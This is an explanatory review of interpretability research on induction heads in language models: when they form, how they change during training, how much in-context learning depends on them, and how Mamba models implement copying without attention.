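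Forming induction heads earlier does not necessarily lower the final loss. With a fixed total of a billion training tokens and a context of 1,024, larger batches always made the heads form earlier or at about the same point, but the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and got worse beyond that. Larger batches leave the model fewer updates to learn everything else.

### What the training text must contain

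The training text also has to contain enough repetition for copying to be useful. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. More than 95% of such short texts contain no repeated pair of tokens, so a head that looked for one would almost never help. Raw scores can hide this, because a head with only a few tokens to attend to picks the right one fairly often by chance. Aoyama and colleagues calculated that a score must reach 0.72 at a context of 4 tokens, and 0.16 at a context of 16, to be convincingly better than chance.

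Longer contexts contain more repetition but also put more tokens into each update. To separate the two, the researchers kept batch and context fixed and selected texts so that a chosen share of them contained a repeated pair. At a share of 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the scores climb more steeply and end higher, but had no significant effect on when they began to climb. With so few runs, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on timing.

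Two quantities describe the repetition more exactly. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Take this text of ten tokens:

```
402  91  7  55  402  91  7  12  55  30
```

Four tokens occur for a second time (402, 91, 7 and 55), so the frequency is 0.4. The second 402 is again followed by 91, and the second 91 by 7. The second 7 and the second 55 are followed by different tokens than before, so an induction head would have been right in 2 of the 4 cases where it had something to copy, a reliability of 0.5.

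Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real web text, set both quantities to chosen values, and trained 60 models with a context of 64. Induction heads formed in some combinations and not in others. The boundary between them, where the fitted prefix-matching score of the best head is 0.5, is

```
P_B = 0.156 · P_A^(−0.378)
```

where P_A is the frequency and P_B the reliability. For a frequency of 0.1, 0.1^(−0.378) is 2.39, so the reliability has to be at least 0.37. At a frequency of 0.5 it has to be 0.20, and at a frequency of 0.01 it has to be 0.89.

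Reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency in this fit. A frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, but induction heads formed only in the second case. This makes sense because a head that copies when reliability is 0.1 is wrong nine times out of ten.

However, the boundary does not hold in real text. The researchers measured both quantities in four collections of text. The last column shows the reliability the formula would require at each measured frequency. All figures use GPT-2's tokeniser.

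| Collection | Context | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web) | 64 | 17% | 7% | 30% |
| CC-100 (web) | 1,024 | 46% | 14% | 21% |
| FineWeb (web) | 64 | 21% | 16% | 28% |
| FineWeb (web) | 1,024 | 53% | 29% | 20% |
| Dolma (mixed) | 64 | 22% | 14% | 28% |
| Dolma (mixed) | 1,024 | 55% | 30% | 20% |
| The Pile (mixed) | 64 | 34% | 35% | 23% |
| The Pile (mixed) | 1,024 | 67% | 54% | 18% |

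CC-100, the text on which Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models, falls well short of the required frequency of repeated tokens at both 64 and 1,024 tokens, yet the models began to form induction heads at both lengths. The artificial texts had no repeated tokens in their first half, so the frequency over the whole text was about half the stated value. Correcting for that lowers the requirement for CC-100 to about 23% at 64 tokens and 16% at 1,024, which is still more than CC-100 contains.

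A likelier explanation is that averages hide the cases where repetition helps prediction. In real text, a second "the" barely helps predict the next word, but a second occurrence of the first half of a surname makes the rest nearly certain. In the artificial text, all repeated tokens were equally reliable predictors. Real repetition is also concentrated in some documents, and a model could learn induction from those. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how much the reliability of repetition varies between words.

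### Skewed word frequencies

Aoyama and colleagues also generated text from scratch and varied three other properties of real language that might help: whether each token affects the next, whether tokens fall into categories whose members behave alike, and how unequal the token frequencies are. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, where the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on.

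Skewed frequencies mattered only near the boundary where induction heads begin to form. When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, no distribution produced induction heads. When both were 0.9, every distribution did, provided that each token affected the next. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, just below the 0.37 that the formula requires, induction heads formed only on text with both Zipfian frequencies and categories, so skew alone was not enough. This result comes from one combination at one setting.

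When the models were trained on text in which the next token did not depend on the current one, but which contained heavy repetition, they learned to copy. Some heads raised the probability of the right token, but no head had a high prefix-matching score. Aoyama and colleagues have no explanation for this and suggest that the models may have found another mechanism, which a search by attention pattern alone would have missed.

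### Which examples matter

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* examined real training text one sample at a time, using influence functions to estimate how much a head's score would change if a sample counted slightly more. It applied the method to four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then checked the estimates by retraining the models with the original settings and order of text.

Ignoring the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) made induction heads form later or more weakly, while duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Doing the same with randomly chosen samples made hardly any difference. The models ended up with similar scores either way, so the selected samples affected how fast the heads formed but were not essential.

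The most influential samples were highly repetitive: XML files, LaTeX source, program code, database rows and nonsense strings such as "Aczg" repeated. Such texts have very high reliability, as Aoyama and colleagues define it. A language model then wrote programs that generated similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction score of all four models by 10% to 16% at the end of the training interval. Patterns taken from the smallest model worked better on the 160-million-parameter model than patterns taken from that model itself.

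In these experiments, the in-context learning score rose and fell together with the induction scores, which the researchers present as causal evidence that the two are linked. This is stronger evidence than the two simply changing at the same time during training. But ignoring repetitive text also deprives a model of practice with every other way of using repetition, so induction heads may not account for the whole change.

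The influential samples were spread evenly over training. When the researchers replaced the samples in the emergence window with samples from earlier and later in training, the replacements worked just as well. Induction scores kept rising even when they ignored 95% of the samples in the window. This makes it very unlikely that an unusual stretch of text around the third billion tokens set off the phase change, a possibility that the Anthropic experiments left open.

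The researchers conclude that induction heads develop by steady accumulation and that the change comes when the model has seen enough tokens. Token count alone doesn't determine the timing, though, because Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed varies widely with batch size. Pythia's batch size is constant, so its results don't show this variation. Ignoring 95% of the samples is like cutting Pythia's batch from 1,024 texts to about 51. By the formula, formation should then take about three times as many updates but still happen.

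### How steady learning can produce a sudden change

If every stretch of training contributes about equally, the sudden rise in scores must come from the model. The softmax causes part of the rise by turning a steady increase in a match score into a fast increase in attention. Another part occurs because the circuit depends on several components, none of which is much use until the others work.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a model that has to learn three quantities whose product matters. In its simplest form, each quantity is a single number, and the product should be 1:

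```
loss  = ½ · (1 − a·b·c)²
da/dt = b·c · (1 − a·b·c)        (and likewise for b and c)
```

The speed at which a improves is proportional to b·c. If all three start at 0.1, b·c is only 0.01, so a barely changes at first, and the same is true of b and c. As each grows, it speeds up the other two. The table compares this with a case in which b and c are already 1 and only a has to be learned.

| Time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
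|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, all three learning | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Product, only a learning | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With three unknowns, nothing seems to happen for more than half of the run, and then the product rises sharply. The learning rule is the same throughout, including at time 8.

Singh and colleagues tested whether induction heads form this way. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a task in which the model sees images of two characters, each with a label, then sees one of the characters again and has to give its label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model cannot memorise them. At first it guesses between the two labels and is right half the time. After a long plateau, the loss drops suddenly as induction heads form.

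They then fixed some of the circuit's computations at their ideal values from the start of training, a method they call clamping, and let the model learn only the rest. If the model learned the remaining part smoothly, that part contained no further interaction.

Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern changed little, but supplying the previous-token head's complete output shortened the sudden change from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. When the matching was done for the model and it only had to learn to copy the label to its output, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau. When it only had to learn the matching, a short plateau remained, which mostly disappeared once the previous-token head was supplied too. Singh and colleagues conclude that the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying interact. Earlier accounts had mostly ignored the copying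 because it seemed easy.

The division into parts also explains some differences in when induction heads form. They formed later with more kinds of characters, because the match took longer to learn, and with more labels, because copying took much longer. Each change slowed only that one part. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could likewise delay induction heads in language models, because there are more tokens to copy. Aoyama and colleagues used one vocabulary in their timing experiments, so their formula cannot show this effect.

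The number of heads also mattered, since a model with only one active head in its second layer learned the task later than a model with all eight. This may be consistent with the finding that size makes no difference in language models, because Aoyama and colleagues' smallest model already had eight heads per layer. Extra heads may help only up to a certain number, and Pythia's 14-million-parameter model may have fewer than that.

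Simpler solutions probably contribute to the plateau too. In a 2024 study by Edelman and others, which Aoyama and colleagues describe, transformers learned to predict sequences built from a few symbols, with rules that changed from one sequence to the next. Their predictions first matched a uniform guess, then predictions based on how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence, and finally predictions based on counts of pairs, which require induction heads. While a simpler rule captures part of the pattern, training pushes the model less strongly toward the better one.

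Language models may not need to build all the parts at once. The previous-token head is useless without the induction head in the image task, but it probably helps by itself in ordinary text, where the last two tokens predict the next one better than the last token alone. If it therefore forms earlier, one of the three quantities will no longer be close to zero when the other two start to grow, and the change should be less abrupt than in Singh and colleagues' models.

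## What stays the same after the heads have formed

Induction heads form within the first few billion tokens of training, but developers then train their models on hundreds of billions or trillions more. During that time, different heads can take over induction, and how the model uses induction heads can also change.

### Which heads do the work

Xu searched all the heads again at every checkpoint of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, so the search also caught heads that behaved like induction heads early on and later stopped. Xu compared the first set of induction heads with the final one using the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In Pythia 1B, the first set has five heads and the final set has three. Two heads are in both sets and six are in at least one, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

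The overlap was also 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE, and it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the cut-off from 30 to 100. These overlaps are low but far above chance. Sets of five and three heads drawn at random from Pythia 1B's 128 would share about 0.1 heads on average.

The same overlap can come from different changes. OLMo kept its one induction head and gained two, so its overlap is low only because the set grew. Pythia and OLMoE each gained some heads and lost others. The table shows the selectivity of some of these heads.

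| Model | Head | When induction heads first appeared | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Layer 4, head 4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | Layer 5, head 7 | 164 | About 50 |
| Pythia 1B | Layer 7, head 0 | Below the cut-off | 113 |
| OLMo 1B | Layer 12, head 8 | 1 | 56 |
| OLMoE | Layer 7, head 15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | Layer 6, head 1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | Layer 9, head 8 | 25 | 165 |

Each model comes from a single training run, and Xu expects other runs to involve different heads. The random starting weights may partly decide which heads become induction heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, took an untrained model with a billion parameters and inserted the output of layer 4, which contains previous-token information, from a partly trained copy. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122,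 and the heads that scored highest were among the top five at the end of normal training. The rise is small, but the result suggests some heads start out slightly better placed to become induction heads.

### Heads that fade

A head can stop attending like an induction head and still matter for induction. Xu removed heads whose induction attention faded during training and measured accuracy on the synthetic induction test. In Pythia 1B, removing the three fading heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they had just formed but did not lower it at the end of training, when all three had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, removing the fading heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points early in training and still lowered it by 4.0 points at the end.

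The effect of removing a fading induction head depends on what the head turned into. One of OLMoE's had become an attention sink, and removing it alone lowered performance by only 0.3 points. Removing head 1 of layer 6 lowered performance by 3.1 points, although that head's induction selectivity had dropped from 156 to 1. It had become a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy.

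Xu argues that finding the earlier copy is one of the steps of induction, citing the effect of removing a head in layer 3 of OLMoE that had been a duplicate-token head throughout and never an induction head. Removing it lowered the score on the induction test by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The test therefore does depend on such heads. But finding the earlier copy is a step of pointer arithmetic, not of the standard circuit, and OLMoE's rotary embeddings make pointer arithmetic unlikely. Redwood's causal scrubbing results suggest another explanation, since the induction heads in its small model had adapted their queries to the changes that duplicate-token heads make.

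Xu concludes that the ability is stable while the heads change, but the ablation results imply that accuracy on the test fell by more than half. Pythia 1B and OLMoE must each have been right more than 10% of the time when their induction heads formed, because a model cannot lose more accuracy than it has. At the end of training, they were right 4.05% and 4.80% of the time. Accuracy may have fallen because the models came to need longer matching prefixes before they copy, and the test provides only one matching token.

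### Different heads, same steps

Tigges and colleagues also saw heads change roles, but found that the overall method survived. They studied how Pythia models complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", and the models reach it in three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
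2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. In another task, predicting the next item in a series, the main head lost its role late in training, just as a head in the last layer got better at it. The model's accuracy hardly changed.

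Tigges and colleagues tested whether the three steps stayed the same by measuring how much each step depended on the expected kinds of heads. They divided the effect of disrupting those heads by the effect of disrupting all the heads that could feed into the same step. The resulting shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed stable at every checkpoint tested after the circuit had formed.

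This is good evidence that a model can replace heads without changing its method, but it covers only one simple task. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. The smallest model's circuit, unlike the others, did not use duplicate-token heads.

### Removing induction heads

Evidence that a model keeps its induction heads does not show how much the model depends on them. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models, the in-context learning score fell. This score measures how much loss falls over the context, not few-shot learning.

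They did not repeat this on the full-scale models because removing every head in turn would take too much compute. Their largest model has 50 times as many heads and 1,000 times as many parameters as their smallest full-scale model, so the full experiment would take about 50,000 times as much compute. Later studies removed only the heads with the highest induction scores, all at once, which takes far less.

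For the 13-billion-parameter model, the evidence that induction heads do more than copy text consists of examples. Olsson and colleagues describe one head that copies literally, one that helps with translation and one that matches patterns. At the end of a prompt containing a made-up classification task, the pattern-matching head tended to attend to earlier instances of the correct label. This would be expected of a head that helps the model learn from examples, but Olsson and colleagues did not test whether the model's answer depended on the head.

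Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran such a test on two larger open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix matching and replaced the output of the top 1% or 3% with its average on ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten heads. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

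In some tasks, the model had to label letter sequences. A sequence such as X H X H got the label "Foo", and one without a pattern, such as Z E W F, got "Bar". In others, it labelled pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels had no meaning, so the model had to learn from the prompt what they stood for. Chance accuracy was 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

| Model | Task | Examples | All heads | Without top 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
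|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Repeated letters | 10 | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs, two labels | 10 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs, four labels | 20 | 78.3% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B | Repeated letters | 10 | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs, two labels | 10 | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
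| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs, four labels | 20 | 77.3% | 67.9% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy on ordinary language tasks improved with ten examples instead of none. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of heads reduced this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Results on other tasks were less consistent. In hate speech detection, for example, removing Llama's induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads.

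Another experiment left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would produce, from each token to the tokens that came right after earlier tokens of the same kind. In most settings, this did nearly as much damage to Llama-3-8B as removing the heads. It usually did more damage than removal to InternLM2-20B, perhaps because a head that cannot attend to the right place still adds misleading output.

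These experiments measure a kind of few-shot learning that suits copying, because the correct label is nearly always in the prompt and each label follows a colon. At the last colon, even a literal induction head would attend to the earlier labels, but it would need a looser kind of matching, which Crosbie and Shutova call "fuzzy", to choose the right one. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute, and they did not check whether the heads they removed had other roles.

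Other research uses "in-context learning" to mean plain copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from each of eight small models and scored them on completing a copied sequence. In Pythia's 70-million-parameter model, removing the head lowered the score by 1.41, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. An MLP layer is much larger than one head, so the comparison is unequal, but it confirms that even copying depends on more than attention.

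### Function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that few-shot learning relies mostly on function vector heads rather than induction heads. Function vector heads carry a summary of the task that the examples show, such as "give the opposite of this word". Earlier researchers found that adding this summary to a model's computation can make it do the task without useful examples.

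To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave the model prompts in which they had shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts:

```
FV score = P(correct answer | shuffled examples, head's output replaced)
         − P(correct answer | shuffled examples)
```

A head scores high if its output alone helps restore the correct answer.

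The top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score were mostly different heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The lack of overlap means little in the smallest models, because 2% of the 48 heads in Pythia 70M is a single head. The two scores are still related, since function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads typically ranked in the same range by function vector score.

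This correlation can mislead because some of the top induction heads also carry the task. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without allowing for this overlap, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment but kept the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. When they instead kept the top induction heads and removed other function vector heads, accuracy still fell substantially.

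Yin and Steinhardt's comparison favours function vector heads because they chose those heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. They tested the models on different tasks from those used to choose the heads, which makes the result more convincing but does not remove the imbalance. Keeping the top function vector heads also keeps every head that does both jobs, so anything those heads achieve by induction counts towards the function vector mechanism.

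Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much loss falls over the course of a text and got a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap narrowed in larger models. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the small-model ablations by Olsson and colleagues. The MLP layers in the Pythia and GPT-2 models may partly explain the difference, since they can compensate for some of what a missing head would have done.

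In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about update 1,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens) and function vector heads at about update 16,000 (roughly 34 billion). Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads might be a stepping stone to function vector heads, although some function vector heads never had high induction scores.

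This may also explain some of the heads that fade in Xu's analysis. Xu classified heads only by where they attended on random tokens, which contain no examples for a head to summarise. A head that normally summarises examples could therefore attend mostly to the first token and look like an attention sink. Both studies include Pythia models with a billion parameters, but neither tested whether Xu's fading heads carry task information.

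### Copying words instead of tokens

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe another kind of head, which they call a concept induction head. A tokeniser may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is repeated, an ordinary induction head at "w" attends to the earlier "ax" and copies it. A concept induction head attends to the end of the upcoming word and copies the meaning of the whole word.

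Researchers looked for two kinds of induction head, one that copies single tokens and one that carries whole words, in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They gave each model a passage that ended just before a repeated word, then copied one head's output into a second run in which the first half of the passage was different. If this made the repeated word's first token more likely, the head was probably copying single tokens, and if it made the second token more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word. The highest-scoring heads on the first test were mostly different from those on the second.

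Feucht and colleagues then removed the top heads of each kind while the models continued lists of ten words. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy random tokens but could still translate. Without the concept-copying heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy literally. It could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, presumably because either kind of head is enough. The two Llama models and OLMo behaved similarly, but removing the token-copying heads had less clear effects in Pythia.

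The difference also appears in the outputs. With their top 32 token-copying heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it should have copied word for word, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

Function vector heads have yet another role. Feucht and colleagues took head outputs from a prompt that translates one word and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word between other languages. When they inserted the outputs of concept-copying heads, the model gave the first prompt's word in the second prompt's language. When they inserted the outputs of function vector heads, the model kept the second prompt's word but changed the language. The roles are not entirely separate, because in both Llama models the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function vector score.

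These experiments measure how well a model copies and translates lists, which is closer to few-shot learning than to a fall in loss. They also make the translation head in Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model less surprising. But a head that attends to the end of a word does not always attend to the token after the earlier match, so the usual definition of an induction head would exclude many concept-copying heads.

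### Training models to copy less

Şahin and colleagues changed the training itself to test whether a model needs induction heads to develop its other abilities. Their method, HAPAX, ignores a token's loss when the token completes a pair that has already occurred in the text. Take this text again:

```
402  91  7  55  402  91  7  12  55  30
```

The second 91 and the second 7 complete pairs that occurred before, so HAPAX leaves them out of the training loss. The 12 still counts, because the earlier 7 was followed by 55. An induction head would wrongly predict 55 there, which would raise the loss. HAPAX therefore removes the reward for correct copying and still penalizes copying errors.

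Şahin and colleagues used HAPAX to train a one-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens, with Pythia's settings, and trained a second model normally. HAPAX ignored 31.7% of the tokens. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, and many of them peaked suddenly and then declined. With HAPAX, only one head reached that score, after about 1,800 updates. Six of the HAPAX model's ten best prefix-matching heads made the correct token less likely.

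After 5,000 updates, the normal model copied random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. The researchers trained a third model ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random, and it reached 93.5%, so the HAPAX model's lower accuracy did not come simply from training on fewer tokens.

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, models with 1.7 billion parameters and a dedicated copying component usually ended up with a single sharp induction head. Attention heads seem to do less of the copying when the model can copy another way, just as they do when copying is no longer useful.

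Şahin and colleagues measured few-shot learning on 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in which the model should produce a new answer instead of copying one. The table gives average accuracy with five examples. In the last two columns, none of the examples had the same answer as the question.

| Tasks | Normal training | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
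| Letters and sequences (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The two models have almost the same average on the ordinary prompts, and few-shot learning began at a similar point in training in both. Function vector heads still developed under HAPAX, which is evidence that they don't need induction heads to develop, although the one strong induction head that remained may have been enough.

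The averages don't show the large difference on sentence tasks, where accuracy fell from 39.2% to 9.4%. In these tasks, the model usually chooses from a few labels that already appear in the prompt. They resemble the tasks that Crosbie and Shutova used, and copying helps a model most on them.

The columns without the answer probably overstate how well HAPAX does. If a question about a film review has only two possible answers and the examples never show the correct one, all five examples show the wrong one. A model that learns from the examples should answer wrongly, as the normal model did 97% of the time. The word-form tasks are a fairer test because excluding the answer made no difference there. HAPAX did better on them in both versions.

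Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter version that ignored tokens merely resembling a repeated pair. It ignored 52.5% of the tokens and reduced average accuracy to 10.9%. This could mean that looser copying matters for few-shot learning, or that the model lost too much ordinary training, which the researchers consider a serious risk. All the accuracies are low, as might be expected of models this small, so the results may not hold for larger models that can do the tasks well.

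### How much of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The case for this is good if in-context learning means falling loss. Nearly a third of the tokens in The Pile complete a pair that appeared earlier in the same text, so copying can improve many predictions. In Şahin and colleagues' normal model, the in-context learning score jumped early in training, while in the HAPAX model it got worse over time. When they scored only tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model showed no jump, and the HAPAX model did at least as well as the normal one.

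Few-shot learning also provides some support for the claim. Crosbie and Shutova found large losses when the answer is a label in the prompt, and few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models starts to improve when induction heads form, long before function vector heads form. The claim also explicitly covers fuzzier heads, so it could include concept-copying heads and perhaps heads that began as induction heads and later changed.

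The best reply is that this stretches the claim so far that it can hardly be wrong, because every head that finds something useful earlier in the text would count as fuzzy induction. The heads that researchers identify by prefix matching do not seem to matter much when a model has to give an answer that isn't in the prompt. Removing them while keeping function vector heads does little damage in models above a billion parameters, and a model trained to copy much less does about as well on such tasks. The falling-loss measure also favours induction heads, since much of what it captures is repeated text.

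The reply is more convincing for few-shot tasks that need a new answer, while the original claim is better supported for falling loss, at least in models with up to a few billion parameters. It is still unclear which is right for classification from examples. Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether the ten or so heads they removed from Llama-3-8B included function vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt did not test that model. Repeating the ablation on the same tasks while keeping the top function vector heads would show how much of the performance drop comes from removing induction.

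## Copying in models without attention

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every position, so an attention head can attend to any earlier token. Mamba doesn't, so anything it will need later must already be in its fixed-size state. It cannot have induction heads, yet it can still continue [A][B] … [A] with [B]. Two studies that traced how Mamba models do this largely agree on the mechanism, but whether it is induction depends on how broadly one uses the word.

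### Inside a Mamba layer

A Mamba layer moves information between positions in two ways. A short convolution mixes each position with the three before it, using the same weights everywhere in the text. The state carries information further. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, write the computation in roughly this form:

```
c_i      = SiLU( conv(x_i, x_(i−1), x_(i−2), x_(i−3)) )
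h_i      = F_a(c_i) ∘ h_(i−1) + F_b(c_i)
s_i      = h_i (W_c c_i) + W_d ∘ c_i
output_i = W_o ( s_i ∘ g_i )
```

Here x_i is the layer's input at position i, SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and g_i is a gate that the layer computes from the current position. The second line updates the state, which is the layer's memory. F_a determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and F_b determines what it adds. Both depend on the tokens at that point, which makes the state "selective". In the third line, W_c c_i determines which part of the state the layer reads.

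The recurrence can also be written as something close to attention. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use a formula by Ali and others for how strongly an earlier position s influences a later position t. For each entry of the state, the influence is proportional to

```
C_t · exp( a · (Δ_(s+1) + … + Δ_t) ) · Δ_s · B_s
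```

C_t comes from the later token and B_s from the earlier one, so they act roughly as a query and a key. The factor in the middle has no counterpart in attention. The number a is negative, and Δ is a step size that the layer computes for each token, so the stored signal fades as tokens go by. If a is −1, 37% of the signal is left after 100 intervening tokens with a Δ of 0.01 each, but only 0.005% is left if each has a Δ of 0.1. A token with a Δ near zero adds almost nothing to the state and erases almost nothing from it. Unlike softmax attention weights, these weights don't have to sum to one, so the contributions of several earlier matches can add up instead of competing for a fixed total.

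### The circuit in Mamba-130M

Wang and colleagues studied Mamba-130M, a language model close in size to Pythia 160M and trained on the same text with the same tokeniser. It has 24 layers to Pythia's 12 because each Mamba layer combines the work of an attention layer and an MLP layer.

The experiments used path patching, which runs the model on a text and on an altered copy, moves one internal value from the altered run into the original run, and lets the change take effect only along chosen routes. They measured how far this lowered the logit of the correct token. The texts were random sequences of the form [A][B] … [A], with 8 to 128 tokens between the two As and 128 examples for each condition. A fall of 9 logits divides the odds of the correct token by about 8,000.

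They worked backwards from the prediction:

1. They changed B to another token and moved the resulting state, as it stood just before the second A, into the original run, one layer at a time. In layer 17 (counting from zero), this lowered B's logit by 8.1 to 10.2. In layer 20, it lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0.
2. They replaced the output of layer 17's convolution at one position at a time. Only the position right after B mattered, and replacing it lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8.
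3. They replaced the input to that convolution. When they had changed B, the input at B's position mattered (9.1 to 15.2). When they had changed the first A, the input at A's position mattered (8.3 to 11.4), and the input at B's position made a difference of 1.5 at most.

Layer 17's convolution combines A and B at the position after B. The state stores the pair with A as the key and B as the value, and the second A retrieves B.

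The last measurement also shows that Mamba, unlike a transformer, performs both steps of induction in one layer. In a transformer, a previous-token head in an earlier layer writes A into B's position. If an earlier Mamba layer had done the same, changing A would have altered the input at B's position enough to matter, but the change had little effect.

The retrieval step has the least direct support, because Wang and colleagues did not replace anything at the second A. But the tokens are random, so the token they substituted for the first A was as ordinary as the original. The only systematic difference was that it no longer matched the last token of the text, and this alone caused a drop of 8 logits or more.

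Layer 17's effect was about as large with 128 tokens between the As as with 8, so that layer's state seems to keep the pair nearly intact. Layer 20's effect shrank to a third over the same range. Replacing layer 12's state caused a drop of about 2 logits at the two longest distances, more than replacing layer 20's did, although Wang and colleagues describe the layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant. A second, weaker route may help the model copy over longer distances.

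Layer 17 is three quarters of the way through the network, as is layer 8 of Pythia 160M, one of the two layers in which Xu found induction heads. This may be a coincidence, since the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

The table sets the two mechanisms side by side.

| Step | Transformer with two heads | Mamba-130M, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Join A to B | A previous-token head writes A into B's position | The convolution mixes A and B at the position after B |
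| Keep the pair | B's position keeps its own key and value | The layer adds the pair to a state that all tokens share |
| Find it again | The second A's query matches the key at B's position | The second A determines which part of the state the layer reads |
| Predict B | W_OV turns B's value into a higher logit for B | The gate and the output matrix W_o do this |
| Layers needed | Two | One |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both models implement the same induction algorithm, though they call the comparison qualitative. The largest difference, in the second row, is where the models keep the pairs from the current text. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes the transformer circuit as an associative memory too, but that memory is in the weights, and the pairs stay at the positions where they occurred. In Mamba, all the pairs have to share one state.

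### One position late

The convolution covers four positions, so at B it has access to both A and B. The layer could write the pair into the state there, but it does so one token later. Wang and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" motif. They found it again on sentences like the one about John and Mary that Tigges and colleagues used, where the convolution outputs that affected the answer always came at the token after a name. Wang and colleagues don't know why the motif forms or what it is for.

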